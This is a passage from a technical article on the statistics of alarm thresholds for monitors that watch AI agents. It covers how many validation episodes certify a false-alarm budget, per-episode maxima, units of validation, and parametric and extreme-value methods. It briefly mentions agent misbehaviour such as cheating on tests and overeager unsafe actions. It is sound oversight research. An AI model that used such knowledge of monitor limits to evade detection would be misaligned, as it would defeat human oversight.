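In practice, Luo and colleagues recommend about 1.5/ε − 1 unsafe examples, or roughly 30 for a 5% limit. They tested their method on a system that warns drivers when another road user is about to get too close. Recorded drives from Boston and Singapore supplied 50 to 70 unsafe situations for setting the threshold. Misses stayed within the theoretical bound, and the false-alarm rate was well below 1%. On a second task, predicting whether a robot's grip on an object would fail, the results showed the trade-off more clearly:

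| Limit on misses | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 10% | 4% |

Luo and colleagues say that their average guarantee needs about 1/ε examples, while a guarantee that holds with high confidence needs about 1/ε². For a 5% limit and 95% confidence, their formula for the high-confidence guarantee gives 600 examples, about thirty times as many as the average guarantee needs. But the formula uses Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't account for how little a rare event's frequency varies. Applying the exact calculation from the previous section to misbehaving episodes gives 59, or about three times as many as the average guarantee needs.

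Only episodes with misbehaviour count here. If one episode in a thousand contains misbehaviour, an operator would have to review about 19,000 episodes to find 19. The proportion of such episodes in the collected data doesn't affect the guarantee, so the operator can look for them where they are more common. But the examples have to resemble future misbehaviour, so 19 attacks written by a red team support a guarantee only about attacks from that red team.

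Setting a threshold to limit misses also doesn't limit false alarms. In the example with two bell curves, a threshold just below the lowest of 19 misbehaving scores misses 5% of misbehaving episodes on average but raises false alarms on 15% of normal ones. A low limit on misses also led to false alarms on the mathematics problems, where Schirmer and colleagues found more of them for Claude Haiku 4.5 than for Mistral.

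With enough examples of both kinds, an operator can check whether any threshold meets both limits. For the two bell curves, keeping false alarms to at most 5% requires a threshold of at least 1.645, while keeping misses to at most 5% requires a threshold no higher than 1.355. No threshold can meet both limits, however much data the operator collects.

### Learning from unlabelled episodes

Past traffic may contain misbehaviour that nobody has labelled. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) shows how to use such data. Its main example is a classifier of freshwater insects that is shown species missing from its training data. The method assumes two samples, one known to be clean and one unlabelled, and a known share π of anomalies in the unlabelled sample.

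Let F₀, F₁ and F_m be the shares of normal, misbehaving and unlabelled episodes that score at or below a threshold. The unlabelled sample is a mixture, so

F_m = (1 − π)F₀ + πF₁, and therefore F₁ = (F_m − (1 − π)F₀)/π.

F₁ is the false-negative rate. The operator can estimate it from measurements of F_m and F₀, without knowing which unlabelled episodes misbehaved. The method then picks the highest threshold that keeps the estimated F₁ within the limit.

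Suppose that 10% of the unlabelled episodes misbehave (π = 10%), and that 97.7% of clean episodes and 89.5% of unlabelled ones score at or below 2. The estimated false-negative rate is (0.895 − 0.9 × 0.977)/0.1, or 16%. If sampling error had raised the unlabelled figure to 90.5%, the estimate would have been 26%. Dividing by π turns a sampling error of one percentage point into an error of ten points, or a hundred if π is 1%.

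The required sample size grows accordingly. To keep the false-negative rate within ε of the target with confidence 1 − δ, Liu and colleagues prove that it is enough for each of the two samples to have

n > ½ ln(2/(1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − π)/π)²

episodes. The next table gives this number for ε = 5% and 95% confidence, along with the detection rates they measured in simulations that aimed for 95%.

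| Share of anomalies | Episodes per sample, by the formula | Detected with 100 per sample | With 1,000 | With 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7,900 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 10% | 315,000 | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| 1% | 35 million | 71% | 88% | 92% |

The formula is very cautious, and much smaller samples came close to the target on average. But when anomalies made up 1% of the unlabelled sample, detection stayed below 95% even with 10,000 episodes. With 100 episodes, the unlabelled sample contained only one anomaly on average.

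The method also needs a good value for π. An upper bound on π preserves the guarantee if anomalies tend to score higher than normal cases, but it lowers the threshold. On six benchmark data sets, overestimating π by at most one percentage point raised detection by 1 to 5 points and false alarms by 1 to 34 points. *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2022), a longer version of the work, tested ways of estimating π from the data. Several gave reasonable estimates, but an estimate that is too low removes the guarantee.

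For most AI agents, misbehaviour is probably too rare for this method. The method could suit a narrow setting where a substantial share of episodes go wrong, such as a task where the agent often cheats on its tests. Liu and colleagues also warn that it doesn't suit adversarial settings, because it assumes future anomalies come from the same distribution as past ones, and an attacker can change tactics.

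### How many misbehaving episodes measure a detection rate

Operators who can't collect enough misbehaviour to set a threshold may still want to know how much an existing threshold catches. The number of detections among misbehaving test episodes follows a binomial distribution. The exact interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, excludes a true detection rate if it would produce a count as extreme as the observed one, in the same direction, less than 2.5% of the time. For a monitor that detects 80% of its test episodes, the 95% intervals are:

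| Misbehaving episodes | Detected | Interval for the true detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 44% to 97% |
| 20 | 16 | 56% to 94% |
| 50 | 40 | 66% to 90% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% |

Ten misbehaving episodes are enough to distinguish a good monitor from a useless one, but not from a mediocre one. Halving the width of the confidence interval for the miss rate takes about four times as many episodes. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses at most 5% of misbehaving episodes, an operator needs to test it on 59 such episodes with no misses, or 93 with at most one.

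Published detection rates often rest on fewer cases. On AgentDojo, Gao had 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. The text monitor detected 22 of them at the 10% budget, which gives an interval of 41% to 74% for its detection rate. The zero detections mentioned above are compatible with a true rate of up to 9%. Anthropic's 17% miss rate on 52 real overeager actions corresponds to nine misses, with an interval of 8% to 30%.

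The test episodes must be different from the ones used to set the threshold. If an operator places the threshold just below the lowest score among 19 misbehaving episodes, the monitor is guaranteed to catch those 19.

A narrow interval for the detection rate applies only to the kind of misbehaviour tested. The agentnorm test used 2,400 planted anomalies of each type, enough to place the detection rate between 4.0% and 5.8% for tenfold results and above 99.8% for unfamiliar tools. A test set with equal numbers of the two would give an overall rate of about 52%, but changing the mix could move that figure almost anywhere between 5% and 100%.

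## What counts as one validation episode

Suppose the 40 validation episodes in the running example come from eight tasks, each run five times. If the five runs of a task get nearly the same score, the highest of the 40 scores is in effect the highest of eight. A threshold set at that score would raise an alarm on an average of 1/9, or 11%, of normal episodes from new tasks, compared with 1/41, or 2.4%, if the 40 episodes were independent. The chance that its true false-alarm rate exceeds 10% would be 0.9⁸, or 43%, instead of 1.5%.

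The n in every formula so far is the number of independent units. Repeated runs of a task, or steps within a run, add rows to the data file but may add little to n. Steps also cause a second problem, because each one gives the monitor another chance to raise an alarm.

### How false alarms add up over an episode

Suppose that a monitor scores every step and has probability p of a false alarm at each. If the T steps of an episode are independent, all of them pass without an alarm with probability (1 − p)ᵀ, so the false-alarm rate per episode is

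1 − (1 − p)ᵀ.

Without independence, as Gao shows, the rate can be anywhere between p and Tp, or between p and 1 if Tp is more than 1. For a false-alarm rate of 5% per step, this gives:

| Chances to alarm | Lowest possible rate per episode | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 22.6% | 25% |
| 10 | 5% | 40.1% | 50% |
| 20 | 5% | 64.2% | 100% |

The rate is lowest if an episode that alarms at one step alarms at every step, for instance because the score depends only on the task description. It is highest if no episode alarms more than once, for instance because the monitor reacts to a login page that appears at one unpredictable step. Testing more steps improves the estimate of p but doesn't narrow the range.

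Anthropic's classifier for its coding agent has a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action. In sessions of 100 actions, anywhere from 0.4% to 40% of sessions could contain a false alarm. If false alarms were independent across actions, the share would be 33%.

Long episodes produce most of the false alarms. If half of an agent's episodes have five steps and half have 20, and each step has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 43% of episodes raise at least one, and about three quarters of those episodes are long.

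### Taking the highest score in each episode

The remedy is to reduce each episode to one number before setting the threshold:

1. Run the monitor on each validation episode from start to end, without stopping at alarms, and record every score that it would compare with the threshold.
2. Keep only the highest score from each episode.
3. Sort these maxima. Their number is n, provided that the episodes are independent.
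4. Find the rank of the threshold from n, the budget and the desired guarantee, as in the earlier sections.
5. In deployment, raise an alarm the first time a score exceeds the threshold.

This works because at least one score in an episode exceeds the threshold exactly when the highest score does. The steps within an episode can depend on each other in any way.

Suppose an operator has 40 independent episodes of 20 steps each and a false-alarm budget of 5%. If the operator pools all 800 step scores, the conformal rule sets the threshold at the 40th-highest score. This limits false alarms to 5% of steps, but if the steps are independent, 64% of episodes will raise at least one. If the operator instead uses only the highest score from each episode, the rule sets the threshold at the second-highest of those 40 scores, and an average of 4.9% of episodes raise a false alarm.

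Using only each episode's maximum score doesn't waste data. If an episode has 20 independent steps, a 1% budget per episode requires a rate of about 0.05% per step, and certifying that rate takes 5,962 independent steps. Certifying the 1% budget directly takes 299 episodes, which contain almost the same number of steps, 5,980. The threshold is also the same, because the highest step score overall is the highest of the maxima. Unlike the per-step calculation, the per-episode calculation remains correct when steps within an episode are dependent, as they nearly always are.

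### A statistic that follows the whole run

The score at each step can also summarise everything that has happened so far. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, start from a verifier, a model that rates an agent's progress after each step. Successful runs take the place of normal episodes. After step t, the monitor computes how much more typical the ratings so far are of failing runs than of successful ones:

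Mₜ = (probability density of the ratings among failing runs) / (density among successful runs).

Nobody knows these densities, so the researchers estimate the ratio. For each step, they fit a logistic regression that predicts the probability g of success from the ratings up to that step. If q is the overall share of successful runs, Bayes' rule gives

Mₜ = (1 − g)/g × q/(1 − q).

They randomly split the labelled runs in half and fit the regressions on one half. From the other half, they take only the successful runs, record the highest Mₜ in each, and use these maxima to set a certified threshold.

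With the exact ratio, the second half would be unnecessary. By Ville's inequality, the exact Mₜ has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α in a successful run of any length. A threshold of 20 would therefore satisfy a 5% budget without any validation episodes. Estimation errors break this guarantee. Sadhuka and colleagues tested a randomised version of the inequality on six data sets, and false alarms exceeded the budget on four.

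The next table shows the results for an agent that answers questions from HotpotQA, a standard collection, with a budget of 40%. That budget is too loose for an alarm that calls a person, but the differences between the methods are easy to see at that level.

| Method | False alarms | Failing runs detected |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's rating with a fixed cut-off | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated Mₜ with randomised Ville threshold | 41% | 84% |
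| Verifier's rating, calibrated on maxima | 12% | 36% |
| Estimated Mₜ, calibrated on maxima | 31% | 78% |

Both methods that calibrate on maxima stay within the budget, and using the running statistic more than doubles detection. Part of the difference may come from ties, because this verifier wrote its ratings as text, and language models that do this tend to use a few round numbers.

Sadhuka and colleagues report that a few hundred labelled runs are enough, but this holds only for loose false-alarm budgets. To keep the average false-alarm rate within a budget α, they certify a limit of 0.9α and allow a 0.1α chance that the threshold exceeds it. This takes 116 successful runs for a 5% budget, while the conformal rule would need 19 to guarantee the average rate. For a 1% budget, it takes 765. On their mathematics problems, the agent succeeded 57% of the time and half of the runs were used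 for the regressions, so 765 successes would require about 2,700 labelled runs. Their smallest trial on these problems used 100 labelled runs, which leaves about 28 successes for setting the threshold and rules out budgets below roughly 15%.

### Thresholds that change during a run

A single threshold for the whole episode can be too high at the start if normal scores tend to rise later. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, met this problem with robots that push, stack and fold objects. Their monitor combines two scores, one for unfamiliar camera images and one for uncertainty about the next movements, and raises an alarm only when both exceed their thresholds. They compared three kinds of threshold, all set from successful runs:

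- **Constant:** a quantile of the runs' highest scores.
- **Band:** a curve that follows the average score over time, plus a margin. One group of runs supplies the average. Each run in another group supplies its largest deviation from that average, and a quantile of these deviations sets the margin.
- **Separate limits:** a limit for each time step, based only on the scores at that step.

The band still reduces each run to a single number, its largest deviation, so the false-alarm guarantee covers the whole run. Separate limits have no such guarantee, because a normal run can trigger a false alarm by exceeding any one of them. The results below are averages over five tasks and budgets from 1% to 10%. Detection time is a share of the maximum run length, measured only for failures the monitor caught.

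| Threshold | False alarms | Failures detected | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 13% | 59% | 45% |
| Band | 16% | 72% | 47% |
| Separate limits | 35% | 91% | 30% |

Separate limits caught more failures, and sooner, but more than a third of successful runs set off a false alarm. Compounding over time steps doesn't explain all of these false alarms. Many test runs took place under altered conditions, such as blocks of a different size, and even the two thresholds with a guarantee exceeded the false alarm budget.

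A time-varying threshold needs more data than a constant one because some runs must be used to estimate the average curve. Römer and colleagues had only ten successful runs for each task on a real robot. Under the conformal rule, ten maxima give a finite threshold only for false-alarm budgets of at least 1/11, or 9.1%. If half of the runs are used for the average curve, the remaining five raise that minimum to 1/6, or about 17%. The researchers also reused the calibration runs to train the image score, although they acknowledge that the guarantee strictly requires separate runs.

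The time steps also have to be comparable across runs. This is plausible for a robot that repeats one movement, but step 12 of one language-model task may have nothing in common with step 12 of another. *Dream2Discern* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2026) handles differences between steps by converting each score to its percentile among the scores at the same step. It takes the highest percentile from each successful run, uses a high quantile of these maxima as a common cut-off, and converts that cut-off back into a score threshold for each step. The percentiles become unreliable late in long episodes. If only five of 40 validation episodes reach step 30, the normal range at that step has to be estimated from five scores.

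### Several attempts at one task

In the AgentDojo experiment, Gao treated each case as one unit, although the agent attempted it ten times. The 670 scored attempts in the calibration data came from only 103 cases and gave 100 normal maxima. Of the 82 test cases, 31 contained both safe and unsafe attempts. Gao used the safe attempts in these cases to measure false alarms and the unsafe ones to measure detection.

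Gao chose ten attempts as a stress test for systems that may retry a task. To see how much this choice matters, Gao later recalculated everything with fewer attempts per case, including the certified thresholds. These are the results of the text monitor for a 10% budget:

| Attempts per case | Normal test cases | False alarms | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 9% | 64% |
| 3 | 55 | 13% | 74% |
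| 5 | 66 | 12% | 67% |
| 10 | 75 | 20% | 58% |

The rows also differ in which cases they include, because a case counts as normal only if at least one of its attempts was safe and got far enough for the monitor to score it. With one attempt per case, detection ranged from 5% to 94% depending on which of the ten attempts was used, and only four of the ten choices left enough normal cases to certify a 5% budget. An operator therefore has to recalibrate a threshold for single attempts before using it on an agent that retries.

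Repeated units can also end up on both sides of a data split. In the refusal data, 207 of the 969 distinct test requests also appeared in the training set, 52 of them in the part that Gao used for calibration. Removing the repeated requests only lowered the activation monitor's detection rate at the 5% budget from 72% to 71%. But the size of the effect isn't known without checking, so it is safest to split the data by request or task instead of by row.

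### Twenty-three templates

In Gao's web-agent benchmark, the agent operated SuiteCRM, a program for managing customer relationships, and the monitor tried to predict before each browser action whether the task would fail. Several runs shared each task template, so Gao counted templates rather than runs. The calibration data had many rows but only 23 normal templates. Certifying a threshold at 95% confidence takes 29 normal templates for a 10% false-alarm budget and 59 for a 5% budget, so the threshold was infinite at both and the monitor could never raise an alarm.

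The monitor raised no false alarms on the 2,237 scored steps from 173 test runs. This 0% rate is meaningless because the threshold was infinite and no score could exceed it, so Gao reports abstention instead. The scores were still informative, with an AUROC of 0.87 for the monitor that reads activations.

With 23 independent templates, the smallest budget that can be certified is 12.2%. Lowering it to 10% takes six more normal templates, and more runs of the existing 23 wouldn't help.

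### The same archive counted two ways

The clearest measurement of how much the choice of unit matters comes from industrial inspection, where a monitor checks product photographs for defects. A new product category often comes with no more than eight photographs of normal items. Under the conformal rule, eight scores cannot support a false-alarm budget below 1/9, or about 11%. *How Many Categories Are Enough?* (Thai and Nguyen, 2026) examines whether photographs from other categories can make up for the shortage.

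They divided the other categories into three groups. One put the scores on a common scale, another supplied candidate thresholds, and the last tested whether a candidate's false-alarm rate was low enough. They then counted the evidence in the last group both by photograph and by category:

| Unit | Number of units | Threshold found |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 72 to 191 | in 37% to 60% of cases |
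| Category | 3 or 4 | in none of 960 configurations |

The 960 configurations varied the number of photographs, the budget and other settings, but all had the same shortage of categories, so Thai and Nguyen point out that they aren't 960 independent failures. Four categories can't certify a budget below 53% at 95% confidence, even if they produce no false alarms. Dividing the categories differently wouldn't have made it possible to certify a 20% budget. That requires at least 14 categories, and the test could have had at most 13, because each of the other two groups needed at least one.

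Counting photographs is suitable for estimating how the monitor will perform on new photographs from the same mix of known categories. To estimate how it will perform on a category it has never seen, the count must be of categories, and more photographs of the same products don't increase it. Counting categories also assumes that the available ones are a random sample of those the monitor might meet, but benchmark makers choose a benchmark's categories deliberately.

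Runs are grouped by task, and tasks by agent, much as photographs are grouped by category. An operator may learn a lot about four tasks from a thousand runs of them, but very little about a fifth task. The same may be true of a fifth agent after a thousand tasks performed by four others. The analogy doesn't show how large the effect is, because the study included no agents, and runs of one task may vary more than photographs of one product. Operators can check this on their own data. Treating runs as units does little harm if scores vary about as much within a task as between tasks, but if most of the variation is between tasks, n is close to the number of tasks.

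### A rule for choosing the unit

A validation episode should be the unit that someone has to review after an alarm, and it should also be new each time in deployment. In the simplest case, a single run meets both conditions. When the two conditions pick out different units, the maximum is taken over the scores within each unit that gets reviewed, while n, the number of validation episodes, counts the units that are new each time.

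| Deployment | An alarm costs | New each time | One validation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different task in every run | one review per run | task | highest score in one run per task |
| The same few tasks, repeated | one review per run | run | highest score in each run |
| Up to ten attempts, then a review | one review per task | task | highest score over all attempts at the task |
| A threshold supplied for unfamiliar agents | one review per run | agent | highest score in one run per agent |

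If the operator's agent will meet new tasks, the eight tasks with five runs each count as eight validation episodes (n = 8). The operator should choose one run per task at random, without looking at the scores. Using each task's highest score instead would limit how often a task raises at least one alarm in five runs, which is stricter than a per-run budget requires. If the agent will only repeat these eight tasks in equal proportions, and runs of the same task are independent, all 40 runs count.

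Thai and Nguyen use all the photographs by averaging the alarms within each category. But an average can take any value between 0 and 1, so they need a more general inequality. With their corrections for multiple tests, that inequality requires at least 240 categories for a 10% budget, even if none produces a false alarm. Choosing one run per task discards data but allows the exact calculation, and 29 tasks are then enough.

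If a threshold will be used on unfamiliar agents, a 5% alarm budget requires validation episodes from at least 59 agents. The guarantee covers only the average over agents, so one agent in 30 could trigger an alarm on every run without violating it. A customer with a single agent would still have to check the threshold on validation episodes from that agent.

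## Setting a usable threshold from fewer episodes

Without any assumption about the scores, an operator needs 299 validation episodes to certify a 1% budget. With only 40, the operator needs further assumptions or data, such as an assumed shape for the score distribution, the episodes that trained the monitor, or data from other agents. Otherwise the operator has to accept a larger budget or leave the alarm off.

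### Mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation

Suppose that normal scores follow a bell curve, and that the operator's 40 scores have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.3. If these were the true values, the 1% threshold would lie 2.326 standard deviations above the mean, at 4.52. But both values are estimates, and a low estimate of either gives a low threshold. A *tolerance factor* k, which is larger than 2.326, allows for this:

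threshold = mean + k × standard deviation.

The chance that this threshold is too low depends only on n, k and the budget, so we can choose k to make that chance equal to δ. Let z be the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. Then k is 1/√n times the 1 − δ quantile of the noncentral t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and noncentrality z√n. For 20 episodes, a 5% budget and 95% confidence, k is 2.40, compared with a z of 1.645. For 40 episodes, a 1% budget and the same confidence, k is 2.94 and the threshold is 5.32.

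That is only slightly above the operator's highest score, 5.2, which can't support a budget below 7.2% without assumptions about how scores are distributed. Assuming a bell curve supports a lower budget because 5.2 is unusually high for the maximum of 40 normally distributed scores. It lies 2.8 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 2.2 on average for such a maximum.

The next table uses the two bell curves from the section on misses, N(0,1) for normal episodes and N(3,1) for misbehaving ones. The budget is 1% and the confidence level is 95%.

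| Episodes | k | Missed with the tolerance factor | Missed with a certified rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.30 | 59% | 100% (abstains) |
| 40 | 2.94 | 47% | 100% (abstains) |
| 100 | 2.68 | 38% | 100% (abstains) |
| 299 | 2.52 | 32% | 45% |

With 40 episodes, a threshold set with the tolerance factor catches almost as much misbehaviour as one set at the highest of 299 scores. An operator who needs only the average guarantee can use a smaller factor, the 1 − α quantile of Student's t distribution multiplied by √(1 + 1/n). For 40 episodes, this factor is 2.46, which gives a threshold of 4.69.

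These results all depend on the scores following a bell curve. Suppose they instead follow an exponential distribution with mean and standard deviation 1, so that a share e⁻ˣ of normal episodes scores above x. A threshold at the true mean plus 2.94 standard deviations then has a false-alarm rate of 1.9%, almost twice the budget. With 40 episodes, the false-alarm rate exceeds the budget in roughly four validation sets out of five, although the method is meant to limit this to one in twenty. More episodes make this worse, because the factor shrinks towards 2.326 and the false-alarm rate settles at 3.6%.

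If the logarithms of the scores look normally distributed, the operator can calculate the threshold from the logarithms and convert it back. But using the wrong transformation can do as much harm as not transforming the scores at all. For the exponential scores, fitting a normal distribution to the logarithms produces a threshold more than twice as high as necessary, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.002%.

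A plot of 40 scores would reveal a shape as lopsided as the exponential, but it would be much less likely to reveal a rare second kind of normal episode. If one normal episode in 50 runs into a website outage and scores far above the rest, 45% of samples of 40 contain no such episode. In those samples the scores look normal, but the true false-alarm rate is at least 2%.

### Median-based thresholds

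An outage in the sample raises both the mean and the standard deviation. Changing the highest of the 40 scores from 5.2 to 11.8 raises the tolerance threshold from 5.32 to 7.57.

A single extreme score has little effect on the median, so a robust version of the method replaces the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the *median absolute deviation*, which is the median distance of the scores from their median. Multiplying this distance by 1.483 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when scores are normally distributed. Suppose the 40 scores have a median of 1.3 and a median absolute deviation of 0.85, which becomes 1.26 when multiplied by 1.483. Neither the median nor the deviation changes when the top score rises from 5.2 to 11.8.

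The factor 2.94 is too small for this version, because the median and the median distance vary more between samples than the mean and the standard deviation do. A large-sample approximation gives a factor of about 3.4 for 40 episodes, which makes the threshold 5.6.

Resistance to outliers is useful if the outlying episode was included by mistake, such as a misbehaving run that nobody noticed. If it was a normal episode of a kind that will recur, setting the threshold from the median discards evidence that the operator needs.

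### Parametric Neyman-Pearson classifiers

Medical data sets can also fall short of the minimum sample size. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2020) uses a lung cancer data set of 31 patients with mesothelioma and 150 with another type of cancer. Certifying that a classifier misses at most 5% of mesothelioma cases takes 59 such cases for the threshold alone, nearly twice as many as the data set contains.

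Their solution assumes that the measurements follow a multivariate normal distribution in each class, with different means but the same covariance. The score is a weighted sum of the measurements, so it is normal too. For a monitor, the threshold would be

W̄ + t × S/√n + z × V.

W̄ and S are the mean and standard deviation of the n validation scores, and t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The first two terms together give an upper limit for the true mean. The method calculates V, an upper limit for the true standard deviation, from the training examples of both classes.

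The formula works for any n of at least 2. Its advantage over the tolerance factor is that plentiful examples of one class help to estimate the spread of the other. To benefit from this, a monitor's operator would need many labelled misbehaving episodes with the same covariance as normal ones, and few operators have those. V can also be much too large, because it uses the largest variance in any direction. Tong and colleagues tighten it by using only the measurements that the classifier weights. The guarantee also requires a large enough training set. Nobody can check on real data whether the set is large enough, but in the researchers' simulations the limit on the variance almost always held with training sets of moderate size.

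This method still needs separate episodes for training and for setting the threshold. Wang, Xia and Bao (2021) remove this split under the same model in *Non-splitting Neyman-Pearson Classifiers*. They derive a central limit theorem for the error that arises when the same data are used for both, and correct the threshold for that error. In their numerical experiments, the new classifiers performed better than ones that split the data.

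If a monitor already reduces each episode to one number, its operator gains little from either classifier. The tolerance factor requires only normally distributed scores, not normally distributed measurements in both classes.

### Extrapolating from the highest scores

A bell curve fitted to all 40 scores depends mostly on ordinary episodes, but the threshold lies among the extreme ones. *Extreme value theory* instead uses only the highest scores. Its best-known application was setting dike heights in the Netherlands after a North Sea storm broke the dikes in 1953 and killed more than 1,800 people there. Engineers needed a height that waves would almost never exceed, and the records contained too few extreme waves to determine it directly.

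Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, apply the theory to alarm thresholds. They choose a moderately high cut-off u and look at the *excesses*, the amounts by which scores exceed it. For most common distributions, the excesses over a high enough cut-off approximately follow a *generalised Pareto distribution*:

P(score > u + x, given that score > u) ≈ (1 + γx/σ)^(−1/γ).

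Here σ sets the scale and γ sets the shape. If γ is positive, the tail is heavy, so very high scores stay fairly common. If γ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−x/σ). If γ is negative, scores have an upper limit.

Let N be the number of the n scores above u. A new score exceeds u with probability of about N/n, so we multiply the formula by N/n, set the product equal to α and solve for the threshold:

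threshold = u + (σ/γ) × ((αn/N)^(−γ) − 1).

For γ = 0, this is u + σ ln(N/(αn)).

In the running example, suppose the cut-off is 3.0 and only the five highest scores exceed it. The excesses are 2.2, 1.1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.86. Five numbers can't determine the shape, so we try three values of γ and choose σ each time so that the distribution has this mean:

| Shape γ | Threshold, 1% budget | Threshold, 0.1% budget |
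|---|---|---|
| −0.3 (upper limit) | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| 0 (exponential) | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 (heavy tail) | 5.2 | 11.8 |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the tail's shape hardly affects the threshold, because the threshold is close to the highest observed score. At 0.1%, the heaviest tail gives a threshold twice as high as the lightest. The right shape can't be determined from the data, because the five excesses are only about twice as likely under the best-fitting of the three shapes as under the worst. If the operator assumes an exponential tail and the true shape parameter is 0.5, a threshold meant to give a 0.1% false-alarm rate will give 0.37%.

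Even if the shape is correct, the estimated scale σ is uncertain. The mean of five exponential excesses has a standard error of 45%. If the true σ is 45% larger than the estimate, a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate will have a rate of 2.2%.

Siffer and colleagues use far more data. They set the cut-off at the 98th percentile of about 1,000 values, which leaves 20 excesses, and warn that the fit is likely to fail with too few. In 40 episodes, the same cut-off would leave at most one. When γ is near zero, its standard error is approximately 1/√N, or 0.22 for 20 excesses. Estimating γ to within 0.2 with 95% confidence takes about 96 excesses, or 960 episodes even if the cut-off is as low as the 90th percentile. An operator with that many episodes can certify a 1% budget without extrapolating. The theory is more useful for much smaller budgets, because certifying a 0.1% budget without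 assumptions takes 2,995 episodes, and 0.01% takes 29,956.

The researchers tested the method on normally distributed noise, running it 100 times for each of several starting sizes from 300 to 5,000 values. For their false-alarm budget of 0.1%, the correct threshold is 3.09. They describe the average error as low at every starting size, and it fell as the method processed more of the 15,000 values in each run. But they measured the error in the threshold, which understates the error in the false-alarm rate. A threshold 10% too low nearly triples the false-alarm rate, from 0.1% to 0.27%. Normal noise is also an easy case because its tail is smooth and light.

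Their test on real internet traffic measured the share of packets in each 50-millisecond window that were connection requests. With a budget of 0.01%, the method caught 86% of the attack traffic and had under 4% false positives. This doesn't confirm that the method kept to the budget, because it set the threshold per window, while the researchers counted false positives per network connection.

Agent scores can break the method's assumptions in other ways. Ratings from 1 to 10 have no smooth tail to fit. The method is also meant for scores with a single peak, so it can't account for a separate group of high-scoring outages if the sample contains none of them.

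### Calibrating on the training episodes

Some monitors learn from normal episodes of the agent they monitor. An operator with 80 such episodes might train on 40 and set the threshold on the other 40. *Leave-one-out* calibration uses all 80 for both. It trains 80 versions of the monitor, each leaving out a different episode, and scores each episode with the version trained without it.

*Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2024) defines this method and two others that take less computation. The *cross-conformal* method trains ten versions of the detector, each without a different tenth of the episodes. The *bootstrap-conformal* method trains, for example, 100 versions on random samples drawn with replacement. Each sample omits about 37% of the episodes, and an episode's score combines the scores from the versions trained without it.

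A new episode can be scored in two ways. The simpler one trains a final monitor on all the episodes and compares its score for the new episode with the old scores. The other keeps all the versions. For each old episode i, it uses the version sᵢ that was trained without it to score both episodes:

p = (1 + number of old episodes with sᵢ(old episode i) ≥ sᵢ(new episode)) / (n + 1).

With 80 episodes, reusing the data lowers the smallest possible p-value from 1/41 (2.4%) to 1/81 (1.2%). That is still too high for a 1% budget, which requires 99 episodes, half the 198 needed with an even split. Reusing the data doesn't reduce the number needed if the monitor never trained on the agent's episodes, as when a language model rates them according to fixed instructions.

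Hennhöfer and Preisach compared the methods on eight standard data sets with three kinds of anomaly detector. They limited the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false, to 10%. To do this, they used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which judges a batch of m cases together. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/m, and flags those k cases. These are the detection rates on the four small data sets for a detector based on distances to the nearest neighbours, with all versions kept:

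| Data set | Cases in total | Even split | Leave-one-out | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WBC | 223 | 7% | 60% | 64% |
| Ionosphere | 351 | 1% | 28% | 25% |
| WDBC | 367 | 38% | 77% | 78% |
| Breast | 683 | 35% | 77% | 77% |

The large gains from reusing data come mostly from lowering the minimum p-value. On WBC, training and calibration together had at most 111 normal cases, so splitting them left about 55 for calibration, and the lowest possible p-value was 1/56, or 1.8%. The procedure flags cases at that p-value only if they make up at least 18% of the batch, but anomalies made up only about 10%. With all 111 cases, the lowest p-value is 0.9%, and 9% of the batch is enough. Reusing data therefore helps an operator a lot when a split would leave slightly too few calibration cases to flag the expected share of anomalies.

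Away from the limit, the gains shrink or disappear. On a data set of 6,435 satellite measurements, another detector, Isolation Forest, caught 39% of anomalies with the split and 40% with the bootstrap. On WDBC, it caught 23% with the split and 19% with the bootstrap.

In exchange, the operator loses the guarantee. The calibration scores come from different versions with overlapping training data, so the usual argument that a new normal score is equally likely to take any rank no longer applies. Hennhöfer and Preisach call the results heuristic approximations and rely on experiments to support them. The Beta law doesn't apply either, so the operator can't use 299 reused episodes to certify a 1% budget, as they could with 299 separate ones.

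In the experiments, the false discovery rate usually stayed near or below 10%. The clear exception was a bootstrap detector on the Musk data set, where the rate reached 18.9%. That detector scored new cases with one final model, while the old scores came from combinations of bootstrap versions. If the two kinds of score differ systematically, they can't be compared fairly. Keeping all the versions lowered the rate to 7.6%, but 100 models then have to score each new case.

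### Smoothed p-values

nonconform, the Python package by Hennhöfer and colleagues, offers another way around the smallest p-value. It replaces the count of higher scores with a *kernel density estimate*, which spreads each validation score into a small bump and adds up the bumps. The p-value is the area of the estimate beyond the new score, so it can be arbitrarily small.

With bell-shaped bumps, the smoothed p-value of a score s is

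p = average over all validation scores sᵢ of 1 − Φ((s − sᵢ)/h),

where h is the width of the bumps and Φ is the normal distribution function. A common rule of thumb, 1.06 × standard deviation × n^(−1/5), gives h = 0.66 for the 40 scores. The threshold is then 5.4 for a 1% budget and 6.4 for 0.1%. A score of 50, which had a conformal p-value of 2.4%, now has one of practically zero.

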